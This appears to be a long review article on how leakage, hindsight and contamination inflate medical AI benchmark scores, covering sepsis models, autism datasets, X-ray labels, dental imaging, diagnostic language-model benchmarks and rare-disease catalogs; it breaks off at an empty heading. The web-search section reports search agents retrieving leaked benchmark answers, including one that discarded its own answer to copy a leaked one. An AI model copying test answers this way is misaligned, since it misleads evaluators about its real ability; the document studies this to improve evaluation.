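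The second version of the model did much better on the same kind of test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, evaluated it over 227,091 hospital visits at four American health systems, including Michigan. Its AUROC was between 0.82 and 0.92, depending on the site, when the team counted predictions made before patients met the criteria for sepsis, and between 0.80 and 0.90 when they counted only predictions made before the first order for antibiotics, lactate or a culture. At Michigan the drop was 2 points, compared with the 15 that Kamran and colleagues found for the first version. The two studies used different definitions of sepsis and different patients, so the drops can't be compared exactly, but the contrast is large.

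According to *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026), the second version of Epic's model still uses the inputs that raised suspicion of a leak, including diagnoses, procedures and the drugs a patient has received. Epic changed the type of model and the definition of sepsis, and each hospital now tunes the model on its own patients. A list of inputs can therefore raise the suspicion of a leak, but an evaluator has to cut off the data at decision time to measure its effect.

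Wong and colleagues found a different weakness, frequent false alarms. At a threshold that caught 60% of sepsis cases, 74% to 87% of the patients the model flagged did not have sepsis. The researchers also had to exclude 10% to 30% of the sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet. By Epic's count, more than 100 organizations still used the old version as of August 2025.

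Even a cutoff at the onset of sepsis may make a model look better than it is. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment times* describes a survey in which 153 clinicians read vignettes based on eight real cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the definition of sepsis that many models use as their label. A model could therefore predict sepsis several hours before the patient meets that definition and still be later than a doctor.

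### Labels built from the inputs

Even when the model's inputs are cut off at the first order, the label still depends on what doctors ordered. In the study by Wong and colleagues, a patient could count as septic only if someone had taken a culture and given at least two doses of antibiotics around the same time. A patient whose sepsis everyone overlooked would be labeled as not septic. So the AUROC of 0.80 to 0.90 partly measures how well the model predicts which patients doctors will suspect of having sepsis, and it can't show whether the model finds the patients they miss.

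In the first version, the inputs overlapped more directly with the outcome. The US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI) noted in 2021 that the developer's definition of sepsis was based on the treatment and care patients had received for it. Antibiotics were also among the model's inputs, so the inputs could include parts of the outcome the model was meant to predict.

In autism screening, the overlap between input and label can be complete. In *Label leakage unmasked*, Ben Ammar and Karamti (2026) audited two public datasets that researchers have used to train "autism detection" models, often with reported accuracies above 95%. One covers 1,054 toddlers and the other 6,075 children, adolescents and adults. Each record contains ten questionnaire answers, a few facts about the person and a label for autistic traits. The label is based on the questionnaire score, which is calculated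 from those ten answers, and not on a doctor's diagnosis.

The rule is exact for toddlers. All 728 who scored above 3 are labeled "yes", and the other 326 are labeled "no". In the older group, everyone labeled "yes" scored at least 6, but so did 1,076 people labeled "no", and Ben Ammar and Karamti call this rule approximate. But the best models that were given the score made essentially no mistakes in either group, which would be hard to explain if the older group's labels only loosely followed the score. Those labels probably follow an exact rule too, with a cutoff other than 6.

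The audit merged the two datasets and trained the same models on successively smaller sets of inputs.

| What the model received | Best AUROC |
|---|---|
| Questionnaire score, ten answers and demographic facts | 1.000 |
| Ten answers and demographic facts | 0.946 |
| Demographic facts only | 0.766 |
| Demographic facts without age | 0.536 |

The demographic facts were age, sex, jaundice at birth and a family history of autism. Even the 0.766 is too high, because 69% of the labels are positive in the toddler dataset, compared with about 30% in the other. A model can use age to tell which dataset a record came from, and can often predict the label from that alone. When the two datasets were tested separately, the demographic facts gave an AUROC of 0.615 for toddlers and 0.733 for the older group.

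These lower figures don't measure how well AI can detect autism, because a screening model has almost nothing to work with once parents' answers about their child's behavior are removed. The model ought to use those answers, but the same answers also define the label. Ben Ammar and Karamti, whose audit method is called CLEAR-RD, say that such a model needs to be tested against clinicians' diagnoses. They cite another team that did this with the toddler questionnaire and found that a few of its items still had predictive value. When the inputs define the label, the evaluator has to replace the label, whereas a billing code recorded after the outcome has to be removed from the inputs.

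Many other medical labels, including depression scores, risk scores computed from hospital records, and sleep or activity categories from wearable devices, come from fixed rules. A model that reproduces one of these labels from the same data the rule uses may save some calculation, but it adds no new information about the patient.

### Labels copied from another visit

A label can also come from the wrong part of the record. *Leakage- and Label-Aware Benchmarking of Class-Imbalance Strategies* (Bui, Tran and colleagues, 2026) began as a comparison of methods for handling rare diseases, but the results were suspiciously good. The data were 29,083 chest X-rays from 10,479 patients, with labels for eight conditions and some measurements from each patient's record.

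They traced the labels to their source. For nearly every patient, the dataset's creators had searched the billing codes from one admission for keywords and applied the result to all of that patient's X-rays, even those taken years apart. Only 36% of the X-rays had labels from their own admission, and 32% had labels from a later one. A patient could therefore be labeled as having pneumonia on an X-ray taken long before the infection.

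Keyword matching also mislabeled patients. "Lung cancer" matched any code with the words "malignant neoplasm", so only 14% of the patients labeled with lung cancer had a cancer that began in the lung. The most common match for "fracture" was a code for osteoporosis *without* a current fracture.

The models still scored well because the dataset also repeated each patient's measurements on every X-ray, and the combination of values was nearly unique to the patient, so it could identify them. Bui and colleagues had at first divided the data by X-ray and not by patient, so 77% of the test X-rays belonged to patients whose other X-rays were in the training data, with the same measurements and the same labels.

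To test how well this alone would work, they wrote a lookup table that found an earlier X-ray with the same measurements and copied its labels. On the F2 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and gives more weight to finding cases than to avoiding false alarms, the table got 0.717 and the best model 0.737. Models that used only the measurements scored 0.930 on patients they had seen before and 0.322 on new ones, slightly below the 0.335 they would have scored by marking every label positive for every new patient.

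Strictly speaking, this is training contamination, because the answers were in the training data and the input only helped the model find them. Removing the fingerprint alone would not have made the benchmark sound, because two thirds of the X-rays would still have had labels from another admission. Bui and colleagues rebuilt the labels admission by admission, kept each patient's X-rays on one side of the split, and replaced the copied measurements with the patient's age and the diagnoses known when the X-ray was taken. Models with that history beat the all-positive guess, so earlier diagnoses are useful to a model if they really do predate the X-ray.

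### Labels read from the same image

In image studies, the labels often come from an expert who looks at the images rather than from billing codes. In 34 of the 44 dental studies that Alkhattab and Bokhary reviewed, the label came from the same image the model received or from an unstated source. They did not select the studies systematically, so the share in the wider literature may differ.

A model that agrees with the dentist's reading is accurate only if the image shows all of the disease. In the comparison with tissue from human cadavers, which covered 67 teeth, a single digital X-ray showed 27% of the diseased sites, so a model that matched the dentist's reading perfectly would miss about three quarters of them. Adding a second X-ray from another angle raised the share to 38%, and cone-beam CT, a three-dimensional scan, showed 89%.

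Adding a second dentist only partly helps, because both can miss disease that the X-ray doesn't show. When two specialists read 1,717 X-rays in another study, they disagreed on 22% of the teeth. More training or discussion could reduce that disagreement, but it wouldn't reveal the hidden disease, which is more likely to be small and early. In one simulation, damage confined to the spongy inner bone stayed invisible until it was 1 millimeter across at the front teeth and 3 millimeters at the molars. A model tested against X-ray readings therefore isn't penalized for missing small, early disease, where help would be most useful.

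The cadaver figures come from very few bodies, and living patients may differ. In a clinical series that used cone-beam CT as the reference, ordinary X-rays showed 55% of the disease. Under Alkhattab and Bokhary's scenario, in which the model detects only what the dentist would have marked, a reported sensitivity of 90% would then correspond to about 50% when measured against CT. A real model might do better, because some lesions that dentists overlook leave faint traces in the texture of the image. A model could in principle learn to use these traces, but not if its training labels mark those teeth as healthy.

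When researchers checked the commercial product against cone-beam CT, it found only 47.9% of the diseased teeth, while clinicians reading the same X-rays found 65.3%. The product's other evaluation, which used readings of the same images as its reference, reported 92.3%. A buyer who had seen only that figure would be unlikely to guess that the software might do worse than a dentist.

Studies that use better scanners can still have this problem. Eleven of the 44 studies gave the model cone-beam CT scans, and none of the eleven had a reference independent of the scan. Only six studies in the review checked the model against a suitable reference it had not seen, which was cone-beam CT in five and tissue in one. All six gave the model ordinary X-rays. Scanning every patient a second time is expensive and exposes people to radiation, but it isn't always necessary. Researchers can select a subsample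 of patients by a known rule, use the better test only on those patients, and correct the overall figures statistically.

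## Do written patient cases give the diagnosis away to language models?

Models that predict death or sepsis mostly use codes and measurements. A language model usually gets a written account of the patient, and the person who wrote it often knew the diagnosis and may hint at it without naming it.

### How a patient becomes a test case

DiagGym, a simulated hospital for training and testing diagnostic AI, builds its cases from discharge summaries, as many benchmarks do. A language model reads the patient's record and discharge note and writes a short account of the patient's condition before admission. A filter then rejects any account that contains the name of the diagnosis.

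Other builders use published case reports. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *MedReaMM*, collected 2,867 of them from medical journals and case-report websites. One language model extracted each patient's history, symptoms and test results, and another removed interpretations from the image captions. Medical students and senior physicians then threw out unsuitable cases, including those whose text did not contain enough information to support the diagnosis. Only 625 cases remained. Wei and colleagues want to know whether a model can draw the right conclusion once all the evidence is in, and for that claim the selection is reasonable. The score is a poor forecast of how the model would do with a new patient, because a doctor on duty has no guarantee that the facts in front of her are sufficient. (The same kind of report also feeds the catalogs that some diagnostic programs consult, as Ahmed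 and colleagues found.)

When a model orders a test that the patient never had, many benchmarks have a simulator invent the result. Answering "not available" would reveal which tests the doctors thought worthwhile. In SDBench, a benchmark from Microsoft, the simulator is a language model that has the full case file, including the final diagnosis. In AgentClinic, the language models that play the patients receive the symptoms but not the diagnosis.

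### What happened when models read four versions of the same case

Zhu and colleagues designed an audit, HINDAUDIT, to find where hindsight enters benchmarks of this kind. They looked at three routes: builders may tell the simulator the diagnosis, the simulator may pick up hints from the rest of the discharge summary, or the case text given to the model under test may contain the hints.

The records came from MIMIC-IV, the Boston hospital database used to build many of the models that predict death. Zhu and colleagues took emergency and urgent admissions and excluded injuries, psychiatric conditions, transfers and patients whose diagnosis doctors already knew. They kept one admission per patient and the 50 most common groups of diagnoses, which left 27,489 patients. They used most of these patients to train simple classifiers and one of the simulators, and set aside two groups of about 2,750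 each for validation and testing.

Four language models, the largest with 32 billion parameters, read one version of a case at a time and ranked the 50 groups of diagnoses. An answer counted as correct only if the model ranked the true group first, so random guessing would score 2%.

| Version of the case | What it contains | Four models, 1,053 patients | Same models, 1,091 other patients | Six agents that order tests |
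|---|---|---|---|---|
| Benchmark summary | A model's account of the patient before the stay, written from the discharge record and passed by DiagGym's filter | 39.7% | 36.2% | 37.9% |
| Discharge history | The history section of the discharge summary | 45.3% | 43.1% | 43.2% |
| Presentation-time version | Sex, the triage nurse's record, allergies, past illnesses and family history | 25.4% | 25.0% | 30.7% |
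| Complaint only | Sex and main complaint | 25.2% | 23.5% | Not tested |

The benchmark summary raised average accuracy by about 14 points over the presentation-time version, and the discharge history raised it by about 20. Each of the four models gained 12 to 15 points from the summary, and a fifth that Zhu and colleagues added later gained 17. Adding the triage measurements and past illnesses to the main complaint barely raised accuracy.

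A summary also reads more smoothly than a triage record, which might have helped the models. To check this, Zhu and colleagues had the model that wrote the summaries rewrite the presentation-time version as a narrative too. This raised accuracy by only 1.5 points.

The researchers hadn't planned this comparison. They had registered six other tests in advance, mostly about simulators, and none met its criterion. They compared the case texts afterwards, when a striking result is more likely to be a fluke, so they wrote down a rule for a replication that required both gaps to be statistically significant and at least 5 points wide. On 1,091 patients whose cases none of the language models had yet read, the gaps were 11 and 18 points. The replication makes chance an unlikely explanation, but these patients came from the same hospital, so it doesn't show that other hospitals' records would give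 the same result.

The last column of the table covers six AI agents that read a case, ordered up to eight examinations, received the real results and then made a diagnosis. They gained 7 points from the summary and 12.5 from the discharge history. The gap was probably smaller because the test results contained some of the information missing from the presentation-time version.

The agents' ranking barely changed, with only Phi-4 and the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 swapping places. Phi-4 led by 2.6 points on the presentation-time version, but the summary raised its score by 4.9 points and Qwen's by 8.2, which narrowly reversed the order. The six agents ranged from 7 to 72 billion parameters, and the best led the worst by about 15 points on both versions. A buyer choosing between two models of similar strength has less reason to trust the ranking, and Zhu and colleagues did not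 test that case.

### Why deleting the diagnosis does not close the gap

DiagGym's filter rejected 35% of the summaries for stating the diagnosis, but 47% of those that passed still contained a word from the diagnosis. Zhu and colleagues therefore deleted such words from all four versions, without putting in a placeholder, because a placeholder can itself be a clue. Accuracy fell by 3 to 5 points on every version, so the differences between versions stayed about the same.

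The most informative words were often symptoms, synonyms and abbreviations. For a blood clot in the lung, they included "clots" and "pe", and for one in the leg, "dvt" and "calf". A longer list of forbidden words would exclude the abbreviations, but excluding symptoms such as "melena" (black stool) as well would remove the information needed to diagnose the case.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate this with an invented patient. The triage record describes a 68-year-old woman with weakness, a fast pulse, low blood pressure, and a history of high blood pressure and arthritis, which together fit many diagnoses. A summary of the same stay adds two days of black, tarry stools, lightheadedness on standing, and daily use of ibuprofen, which can cause stomach bleeding. The summary never mentions bleeding, so it would pass any filter that looks for the name of the diagnosis.

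A program needs no medical knowledge to exploit such clues. A classifier that weighs individual words and pairs of words, trained on the other patients' texts, got 48% of diagnoses right from the summaries and 33% from the presentation-time version. The same kind of classifier identified 56% of diagnoses from the discharge history, but only 40% from all the real examination results.

The size of the gap depended on the disease. The summary raised the language models' accuracy by 48 points for a blocked bowel, 45 for an abdominal hernia and 34 for a stroke caused by a blocked artery. It didn't help for headache or for nausea and vomiting, where the main complaint is practically the diagnosis and is already in the triage record. Each group had only 10 to 31 patients, so these figures are rough.

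### How much of the gap is hindsight?

Ordinary questions to patients must account for some of the 14-point gap. A doctor who sees a weak, pale woman with a fast pulse would ask about her stools and painkillers, and could write down her answers before anyone knew the diagnosis. MIMIC-IV has no emergency doctors' notes, so the presentation-time version lacks these answers and the patients' current medications. Hindsight therefore inflates the score by at most 14 points, and the score without it could be anywhere from about 25% to nearly 40%.

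One experiment suggests that ordinary patient history explains a good part of the word classifier's accuracy. Zhu and colleagues deleted whole classes of words from the summaries, including words about tests, treatment and the hospital stay, and retrained the classifier each time. Removing any single class changed its accuracy by less than one percentage point. With all of these classes and the diagnosis words removed, it still got 50% right, compared with 36% from the main complaint alone. It did this without the words about treatment and the stay, which most clearly show that a summary was written with hindsight. But this is weak evidence, because the remaining words may carry the same information, and a writer who knows the diagnosis can reveal it by choosing which symptoms to mention.

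Ling (2026), in *From Hindsight to Foresight*, shows how much it can help to select facts after seeing the whole case. The main experiment used 181 cases that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 could solve when given all the information. In one condition, the model asked for facts one at a time without knowing what it would find. In the other, it first saw the completed case without the official diagnosis, then picked the most useful facts. A fresh copy of the model then made a diagnosis from those facts alone.

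The model was right in 33.1% of cases after asking for information three times, compared with 73.5% when it was given three facts chosen in hindsight. It was right slightly more often with even one fact chosen in hindsight (55.8%) than after twelve requests (52.5%).

Part of the difference comes from wasted requests. About four in ten requests repeated an earlier one or matched nothing in the case, so three requests produced only two new facts on average. When Ling gave both sides the same number of facts, the hindsight choice still led 63.0% to 33.1%. Giving the model that had to ask a menu of possible requests did not help, so the problem was mostly knowing what to look for.

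The inflation in an ordinary benchmark could be smaller or larger than these 30 points. It could be smaller because the facts chosen in hindsight may include decisive test results that a well-made opening summary would leave out, and because a skilled doctor might ask better questions than GPT-5.5 did. It could be larger because the model that chose the facts had not been told the diagnosis, while an author choosing facts from a discharge summary to write a case usually knows it.

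HINDAUDIT's exact figures also may not hold for other prompts or models. When Zhu and colleagues reworded the prompt for one model, its gap shrank from 15 to 10 points for the summary and from 21 to 7 for the discharge history. They tested only open models that they could run on their own machines, all far weaker than the best commercial ones. A stronger model might extract more from a sparse triage record, which would narrow the gap, or detect fainter hints in the summary, which would widen it.

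### Does a simulator that knows the diagnosis leak it?

Benchmark builders have worried more about simulators than about case texts, and they instruct the simulators not to reveal the answer. Zhu and colleagues tested whether the answer leaked anyway by training classifiers to recognize diagnoses from real laboratory results, then giving them simulated ones. Across five simulators, including DiagGym's own, telling the simulator the diagnosis raised the classifiers' scores by at most 1.4 points.

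The simulated results were less informative than real ones. DiagGym's simulator, which its developers trained on hospital records, preserved roughly three quarters of the diagnostic information. General-purpose language models that were only prompted to simulate results preserved between 16% and 62%, depending on the model and the classifier used for the measurement.

It's harder to say whether simulators raise the scores of the models under test. The agent in the registered test got 20.7% of diagnoses right with real laboratory results and 19.6% without any. It effectively ignored the laboratory results, so it couldn't have benefited from a leak in them, and the registered test couldn't have detected one.

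A larger agent did use the results, at least for 175 patients with conditions that blood and urine tests usually establish, such as kidney failure and hepatitis. Its top five diagnoses included the right one 9 percentage points more often when the simulator was given the diagnosis and discharge history than when it was given only the patient's sex and complaint. With the fuller information in the simulator, the agent also did 8 points better than it did with the patient's real results.

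Zhu and colleagues suspect that the simulator made patients too typical. Real patients often have a normal result where a textbook would predict an abnormal one. The simulator changed 61% of these results to the textbook abnormality when given the full file, and 39% when given only the complaint. The agent may then have found the few values it was looking for, even though the results as a whole contained less information than real ones. This explanation is still a hypothesis worth testing on more cases, because they chose this group of patients after the main test and the comparison can't separate the effect of the diagnosis from the effect of the history. They also didn't examine simulated scan or tissue reports, which are written in prose and can hint at the answer in more ways than a column of numbers can.

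### Treatments and other traces of later events

Mentioning a treatment can also give away the diagnosis of a rare disease, because many of these diseases have treatments that are used for little else. Zhu and colleagues cite an audit by Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), *Auditing evaluation artifacts and data leakage...*, which found that language models infer the diagnosis from treatments mentioned in the patient's story. Suppose a report on a child with a swollen liver adds that she improved after doctors replaced a missing enzyme. Doctors use that treatment for only a small number of inherited disorders, so a model could narrow down the diagnosis without considering her symptoms.

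Treatments that doctors chose because of the diagnosis are easier to remove from a case than melena. A patient can report black stools on arrival, but these treatments always come later, so a benchmark builder who knows the order of events can cut them. Case reports often don't make that order clear, since their writers move back and forth in time to tell a better story.

Intensive care notes contain similar clues. *From Sentiment to Signal* warns that a model can appear to predict death by detecting language about comfort care, family meetings or limits on treatment, all of which follow from a decision doctors have already made. It recommends checking that every note predates the prediction, and repeating the analysis without the last 24 hours of each stay and again without the last 48.

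Language models may also show hindsight bias. People who learn how something turned out tend to overestimate how likely it looked beforehand. *Hindsight bias in clinical temporal reasoning* (Matsuura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) looked for the same effect in language models that had seen a patient's later data. According to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026), the models' judgments in comparisons of clinical timelines shifted with the outcome, consistent with hindsight bias. The same paper mentions forecasting research that found limits to how well models can answer as if they had no information about later events.

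If this holds more widely, builders can't rely on telling a model to write a case as if it didn't know the ending. The same problem could affect grading. In *Right Diagnosis, Unsafe Route* (Chen, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a language model judged each decision that AI systems made during a hospital stay. The judge knew the final diagnosis, because that helps in spotting dangers the doctors missed, but was told to consider only the evidence available at the time. Clinicians rated a sample of the same decisions to calibrate the judge's results, but they also knew the diagnosis, so agreement between them and the judge can't show that either was free of hindsight.

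### What the usual leak checks miss

Many leak checks, like DiagGym's filter, look only for a stated diagnosis. Some evaluations instead control when the model sees each fact. *VeriDx* (Cao and Chen, 2026) releases each of its 188 complex lung cases in three stages, so that the model can't use later results in early decisions. But the opening description may still hint at the diagnosis if its writer already knew it.

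The students who screened MedReaMM looked for the diagnosis in the text and captions, for captions that interpreted the image, and for images taken after the diagnosis, such as those showing a recovery. Wei and colleagues removed a case if at least two of the three students flagged it. The students' agreement was 0.68 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, which is respectable, but they still disagreed about a fair number of cases. None of the three checks covers which symptoms the writer chose to include, and it would be hard to design one that did, because a reader of the finished text can't see what was left out.

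*DiagnosisArena* (2025), a benchmark of published cases, tests for training contamination, which it calls data leakage. It compares models' accuracy on cases from different years, since a model that had memorized published cases should do better on the older ones. This comparison would not detect hindsight in the text. Case-report authors know the diagnosis whatever the year, so their hindsight would raise scores for old and new cases alike.

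A more promising approach is to withhold the diagnosis from the writer, similar to blinding in a clinical study. For *LatentDx* (2026), a system for diagnosing rare diseases across hospitals, GPT-5.5 wrote patient stories from lists of symptoms without receiving the name of the disease or the gene that causes it. GPT-5.5 might still infer the disease from the symptoms, and a list compiled by someone who knew the diagnosis could already contain hints.

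Chen and colleagues control the timing of information most strictly. They replayed 300 cases, most of them real heart patients' hospital stays, and let the AI systems see only what doctors could have known by each point. The systems never saw the doctors' assessments, plans or diagnoses. When the date of an event was uncertain, they placed the event on the latest plausible day, so that a mistake in the reconstruction would withhold information rather than leak it.

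Scoring only the final diagnosis would have hidden much of what the study found. In the stays from a Chinese teaching hospital, 55% of the runs that ended in an acceptable diagnosis included at least one earlier decision that could have caused moderate or severe harm. The method still gives the system one hint, because it supplies each day's results whether or not the system requested them, and these show which tests the doctors thought worth ordering.

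Few benchmark builders will reconstruct every case day by day. Zhu and colleagues recommend that those who keep using retrospective summaries at least publish each model's score on a version limited to what was known at presentation, next to the main score. For the four models they tested, this would have meant reporting 25% on the limited version alongside 40% on the full summaries.

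## What happens when a system can look up the test case?

A test case that contains no hint of its answer can still be easy if the system can look up the same case, already solved. Some systems find it in a curated medical catalog, and others find it on the open web.

### How a case report becomes both question and evidence

Programs that use the Human Phenotype Ontology (HPO) to rank rare diseases may consult disease profiles that already include the patient's own case report. This makes them prone to what Ahmed and colleagues call reflexive evidence bias.

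Danis, Bamshad and colleagues (2024), in *A corpus of GA4GH phenopackets*, describe how a published report on a child with a rare disorder becomes a test case. Curators look for papers that list symptoms patient by patient, often in a table, and record each patient in a structured file called a phenopacket. The file holds the symptoms as HPO terms, the diagnosis, and the paper's number in PubMed, the main index of medical literature. The team built its public collection, Phenopacket Store, partly so that developers could test diagnostic software, and in 2024 it contained 6,668 patients from 959 publications. A tester gives the program the child's symptoms and withholds the diagnosis as the answer key.

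HPO curators may read the same report and add the child's symptoms to the disorder's profile, citing the paper as the source. From the next release on, the program would then compare the child with a profile based partly on that child's symptoms. The overlap may grow because, according to Danis and colleagues, the group behind the HPO was updating its annotation process to use phenopackets as well.

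The arithmetic of the main program that Ahmed and colleagues tested shows why this matters so much. For each of the patient's symptoms, the program finds the closest entry in a disease's profile and the most specific category that covers both. It then computes

match = IC(shared category) / IC(patient's symptom), where IC(a) = −log((diseases with a + 1) / (all diseases + 1)).

IC stands for information content, which is high for features that few diseases have. The disease's score is the average match over all the patient's symptoms.

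Suppose that 9 of 9,999 diseases include one of the child's symptoms, and that the right disease's profile lists only a loosely related symptom, in a category that covers 999 diseases. The child's symptom has an information content of 6.9 and the category has 2.3, so the match is 0.33. Once curators copy the child's exact symptom into the profile, the match rises to 1, the maximum. If they copy all of the child's symptoms, the right disease gets a perfect score, which other diseases can at most tie.

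### How much the patient's own report helps

Ahmed and colleagues followed 6,503 published cases through six HPO releases between October 2021 and June 2026. For 3,288 of them, they could identify the release in which the HPO first cited the case's source paper. Before running any evaluation, they set aside a random quarter of the publications, which left 991 cases from 154 publications. They gave the program the same symptoms each time and changed only the catalog.

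They scored the program by reciprocal rank, which is 1 divided by the position of the right diagnosis in its list. The right diagnosis scores 1 in first place, 0.5 in second and 0.1 in tenth, or 0 if it is missing. The mean reciprocal rank is the average of these scores, with every publication counted equally, however many patients it describes. A score of 0.26 therefore doesn't mean that 26% of the diagnoses were right.

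| Catalog the program used | Mean reciprocal rank |
|---|---|
| Last release before the HPO cited the report | 0.26 |
| First release that cites the report | 0.84 |
| That same release, minus every entry that cites the report | 0.05 |

Other changes to the catalog could have caused some of the rise. To allow for them, the study uses a difference-in-differences estimate, which takes the change between the two releases with the report's evidence and subtracts the change without it:

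(0.84 − 0.26) − (0.05 − 0.26) = 0.79.

To three decimal places, the two changes are +0.582 and −0.212, and the estimate is +0.793 (95% confidence interval 0.751 to 0.835). The report's evidence helped in 974 of the 991 cases and hurt in none. Two other ranking programs gave estimates of +0.427 and +0.797.

The controls are publications from the same period that the HPO did not start citing. Their cases gained only 0.002, so general growth of the catalog can't explain a rise of 0.582. Adding invented symptoms, matched to the real ones in number and specificity, didn't reproduce that rise either.

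The size of the estimate is less certain than its direction. The older release contained nothing from the report to delete, so both brackets start from the same 0.26, which cancels out and leaves 0.84 − 0.05. The 0.05 is surprisingly low, because if deleting the report's evidence only restored the conditions of the older release, the score should return to 0.26.

Deleting the new report's entries from the later release doesn't recreate the earlier one, for two reasons. Competing diseases gained entries between the two releases, and the deletion leaves those in place. The deletion also removes too much. Suppose the profile of the child's disorder already had two symptoms, both from an older paper, and the new report confirmed them and added three more. Curators would list the new report as a second source for the first two, so deleting every entry that cites it would remove all five symptoms,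 including the two that the program could have used before the report existed.

Ahmed and colleagues therefore ran a narrower version, deleting only the entries for which the report was the sole source. The estimate fell to +0.372 (0.303 to 0.442). This is closer to the right comparison, because a symptom documented in another paper would be in the catalog even if the child's doctors had published nothing. But the narrower version covers a different set of 868 cases from 123 publications, so the change in what was deleted may not explain the whole difference. Even this version can remove too much, because citations identify papers, not individual patients. If a paper describes twenty patients, deleting its entries to test one of them also deletes the evidence from the other nineteen.

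The score of 0.26 is the natural estimate of how the program would have handled these patients before the catalog drew on their reports, which puts the inflation at 0.58. Performance on future patients is harder to estimate. A second child with the same disorder can fairly benefit from the first child's report, so 0.26 may be too low for her. But 0.84 is too high, because nobody will have copied her own symptoms into the profile before she arrives.

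### How common the overlap is

Ahmed and colleagues chose cases whose reports entered the catalog during the study, so their results don't show how often this happens in ordinary benchmarks. In *CausalOdyssey*, Chen (2026) checked 370 published cases that other researchers had collected to validate a diagnostic program. For 199 of them (54%), the HPO profile of the correct disease cited the case's own report.

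A simple ranking program put the right disease first in 31.7% of those 199 cases and in 15.2% of the other 171. The two groups contain different patients, whose diseases may not be equally easy to recognize. If they are equally easy, the overlap added about 9 points to the program's overall score of 24%.

The overlap also obscured the effect of the method Chen was testing, in which a language model reorders the program's 30 best candidates. Reordering raised the share of correct first choices by 5.8 points in cases without overlap, but by only 0.5 points in cases with it. The gain across all cases was 3 points and not statistically significant, so a developer who saw only that result might have abandoned a method that helps with new patients.

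Overlap of this kind could also affect comparisons between different types of system. Reese, Chimirri and colleagues (2025) tested seven language models and Exomiser, a widely used diagnostic program, on 5,213 patients from Phenopacket Store. Exomiser ranked the right disease first in 35.5% of cases, compared with 23.6% for the best language model, OpenAI's o1-preview.

Exomiser compares symptoms with disease profiles, so it may have used profiles based on the same reports as the test cases. If this overlap helped it as much as it seems to have helped Chen's program, it would account for about 9 points of Exomiser's 12-point lead. That is only a guess, and the language models could also have had an unfair advantage if their training data included the reports. Reese and colleagues don't mention either problem among the study's limitations. The comparison needs a rerun with each patient's source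 paper removed from the profiles.

### Finding the benchmark on the web

An AI agent with a search tool consults a much larger library, and no one records which test cases are in it. In *Search-Time Data Contamination*, Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) were the first to study what happens when such an agent comes across the test itself. They ran three search agents from Perplexity on Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 very hard questions; SimpleQA, which asks for short facts; and GPQA, which covers graduate-level science.

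The agents found copies of these benchmarks on Hugging Face, a website where researchers share datasets. The owners of HLE and GPQA restrict access to the official versions there, but other users had uploaded open copies with the answers. In one log, an agent worked out its own answer, noticed that the copy gave a different one, and submitted the copy's answer. Each agent retrieved a copy for about 3.4% of the HLE questions, 1% of the SimpleQA questions and 2% to 4% of the GPQA questions.

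Han and colleagues then blocked Hugging Face and reran the questions that the agents had found a copy of. Accuracy on those questions fell by about 15 points. On HLE, a drop of that size on 3.4% of the questions would lower the total score by about half a point.

This covers leaks from one website only. The researchers identified copies of a benchmark by looking for "huggingface" and the benchmark's short name in a page's address, so they would have missed answers on forums and blogs. They could also have overcounted, since "athlete" contains "hle". In another experiment, they limited the search to pages published before each benchmark's release. Scores on HLE and SimpleQA fell, which suggests that some later pages leaked answers. However, some of the excluded pages may have been legitimate sources, and Perplexity's filter doesn't have a date for every page.

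### Three grades of contamination

Wang and colleagues looked beyond Hugging Face. They tested Tongyi Deep Research on 6,803 questions from six medical benchmarks. This openly available agent searches the web, reads pages and writes an answer. Its logs record every search and page, so the researchers could sort what it found into three grades.

| Grade | What the agent finds | How the researchers detect it |
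|---|---|---|
| Benchmark metadata leakage | A link that points to the benchmark or to an exam site | Match the link against a list of site names and keywords |
| Question-context leakage | A page with the question's wording or source passage, but no answer | Measure the longest stretch of text that the page shares with the question |
| Explicit answer leakage | A page with both the question and its answer | Ask a language model whether the page pairs the question's exact text with the right answer |

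The first detector is very broad. Its keywords include "question" and "test", so a page about blood tests could trigger it. It flagged between 30% and 74% of the questions, depending on the benchmark. The third is much stricter. When people checked its results on MedQA, a set of American medical exam questions, they agreed with about 95% of the leaks it reported. On part of another benchmark, it found 83% of the leaks that people had identified. It would miss a reworded copy of a question, so the counts of retrieved answers are probably somewhat low.

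The next table shows the agent's accuracy on all questions with search off and on, then on the questions for which it retrieved an explicit answer.

| Benchmark | Search off | Search on | Answer retrieved | Accuracy on those questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 89% | 91% | 34 of 1,273 | 97% |
| MMLU, medical subjects | 92% | 95% | 42 of 544 | 98% |
| MedMCQA | 72% | 87% | 507 of 2,089 | 95% |
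| MedXpertQA | 28% | 41% | 23 of 2,450 | 74% |
| HLE, biology and chemistry | 15% | 25% | 3 of 149 | 100% |
| Medbullets | 73% | 76% | 9 of 298 | 89% |

Once the agent had retrieved the answer to a question, its accuracy exceeded 95% in most of the smaller groups into which Wang and colleagues divide such questions. They write that accuracy exceeds 95% however hard the benchmark, but on MedXpertQA, a harder exam with ten options per question, the agent still got about a quarter of such questions wrong. Finding the question without the answer didn't seem to help. Accuracy in those groups was 69% on MedQA and 62% on MedMCQA, well below the agent's average.

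### Why near-perfect accuracy on leaked questions adds so little

The agent got 97% of the leaked MedQA questions right, but it scored 89% on the whole benchmark without any search. If the leaked questions were of average difficulty, it would have answered about 30 of the 34 correctly anyway. In that case, the leak added about three correct answers across the 1,273 questions, which raised the score by 0.2 percentage points.

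Search raised the agent's score on MedXpertQA by 12 points, but the detector found leaked answers for fewer than 1% of the questions. Even if the agent would have gotten all of those questions wrong without the leaks, copying would explain at most 0.7 of the 12 points. The rest came from pages that helped in other ways or from leaks that the detector missed.

MedMCQA, which comes from Indian medical entrance exams, is the only benchmark with many leaks. Students have shared these questions online for years, and the agent found the answers to nearly a quarter of them.

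### Are leaked questions as hard as the others?

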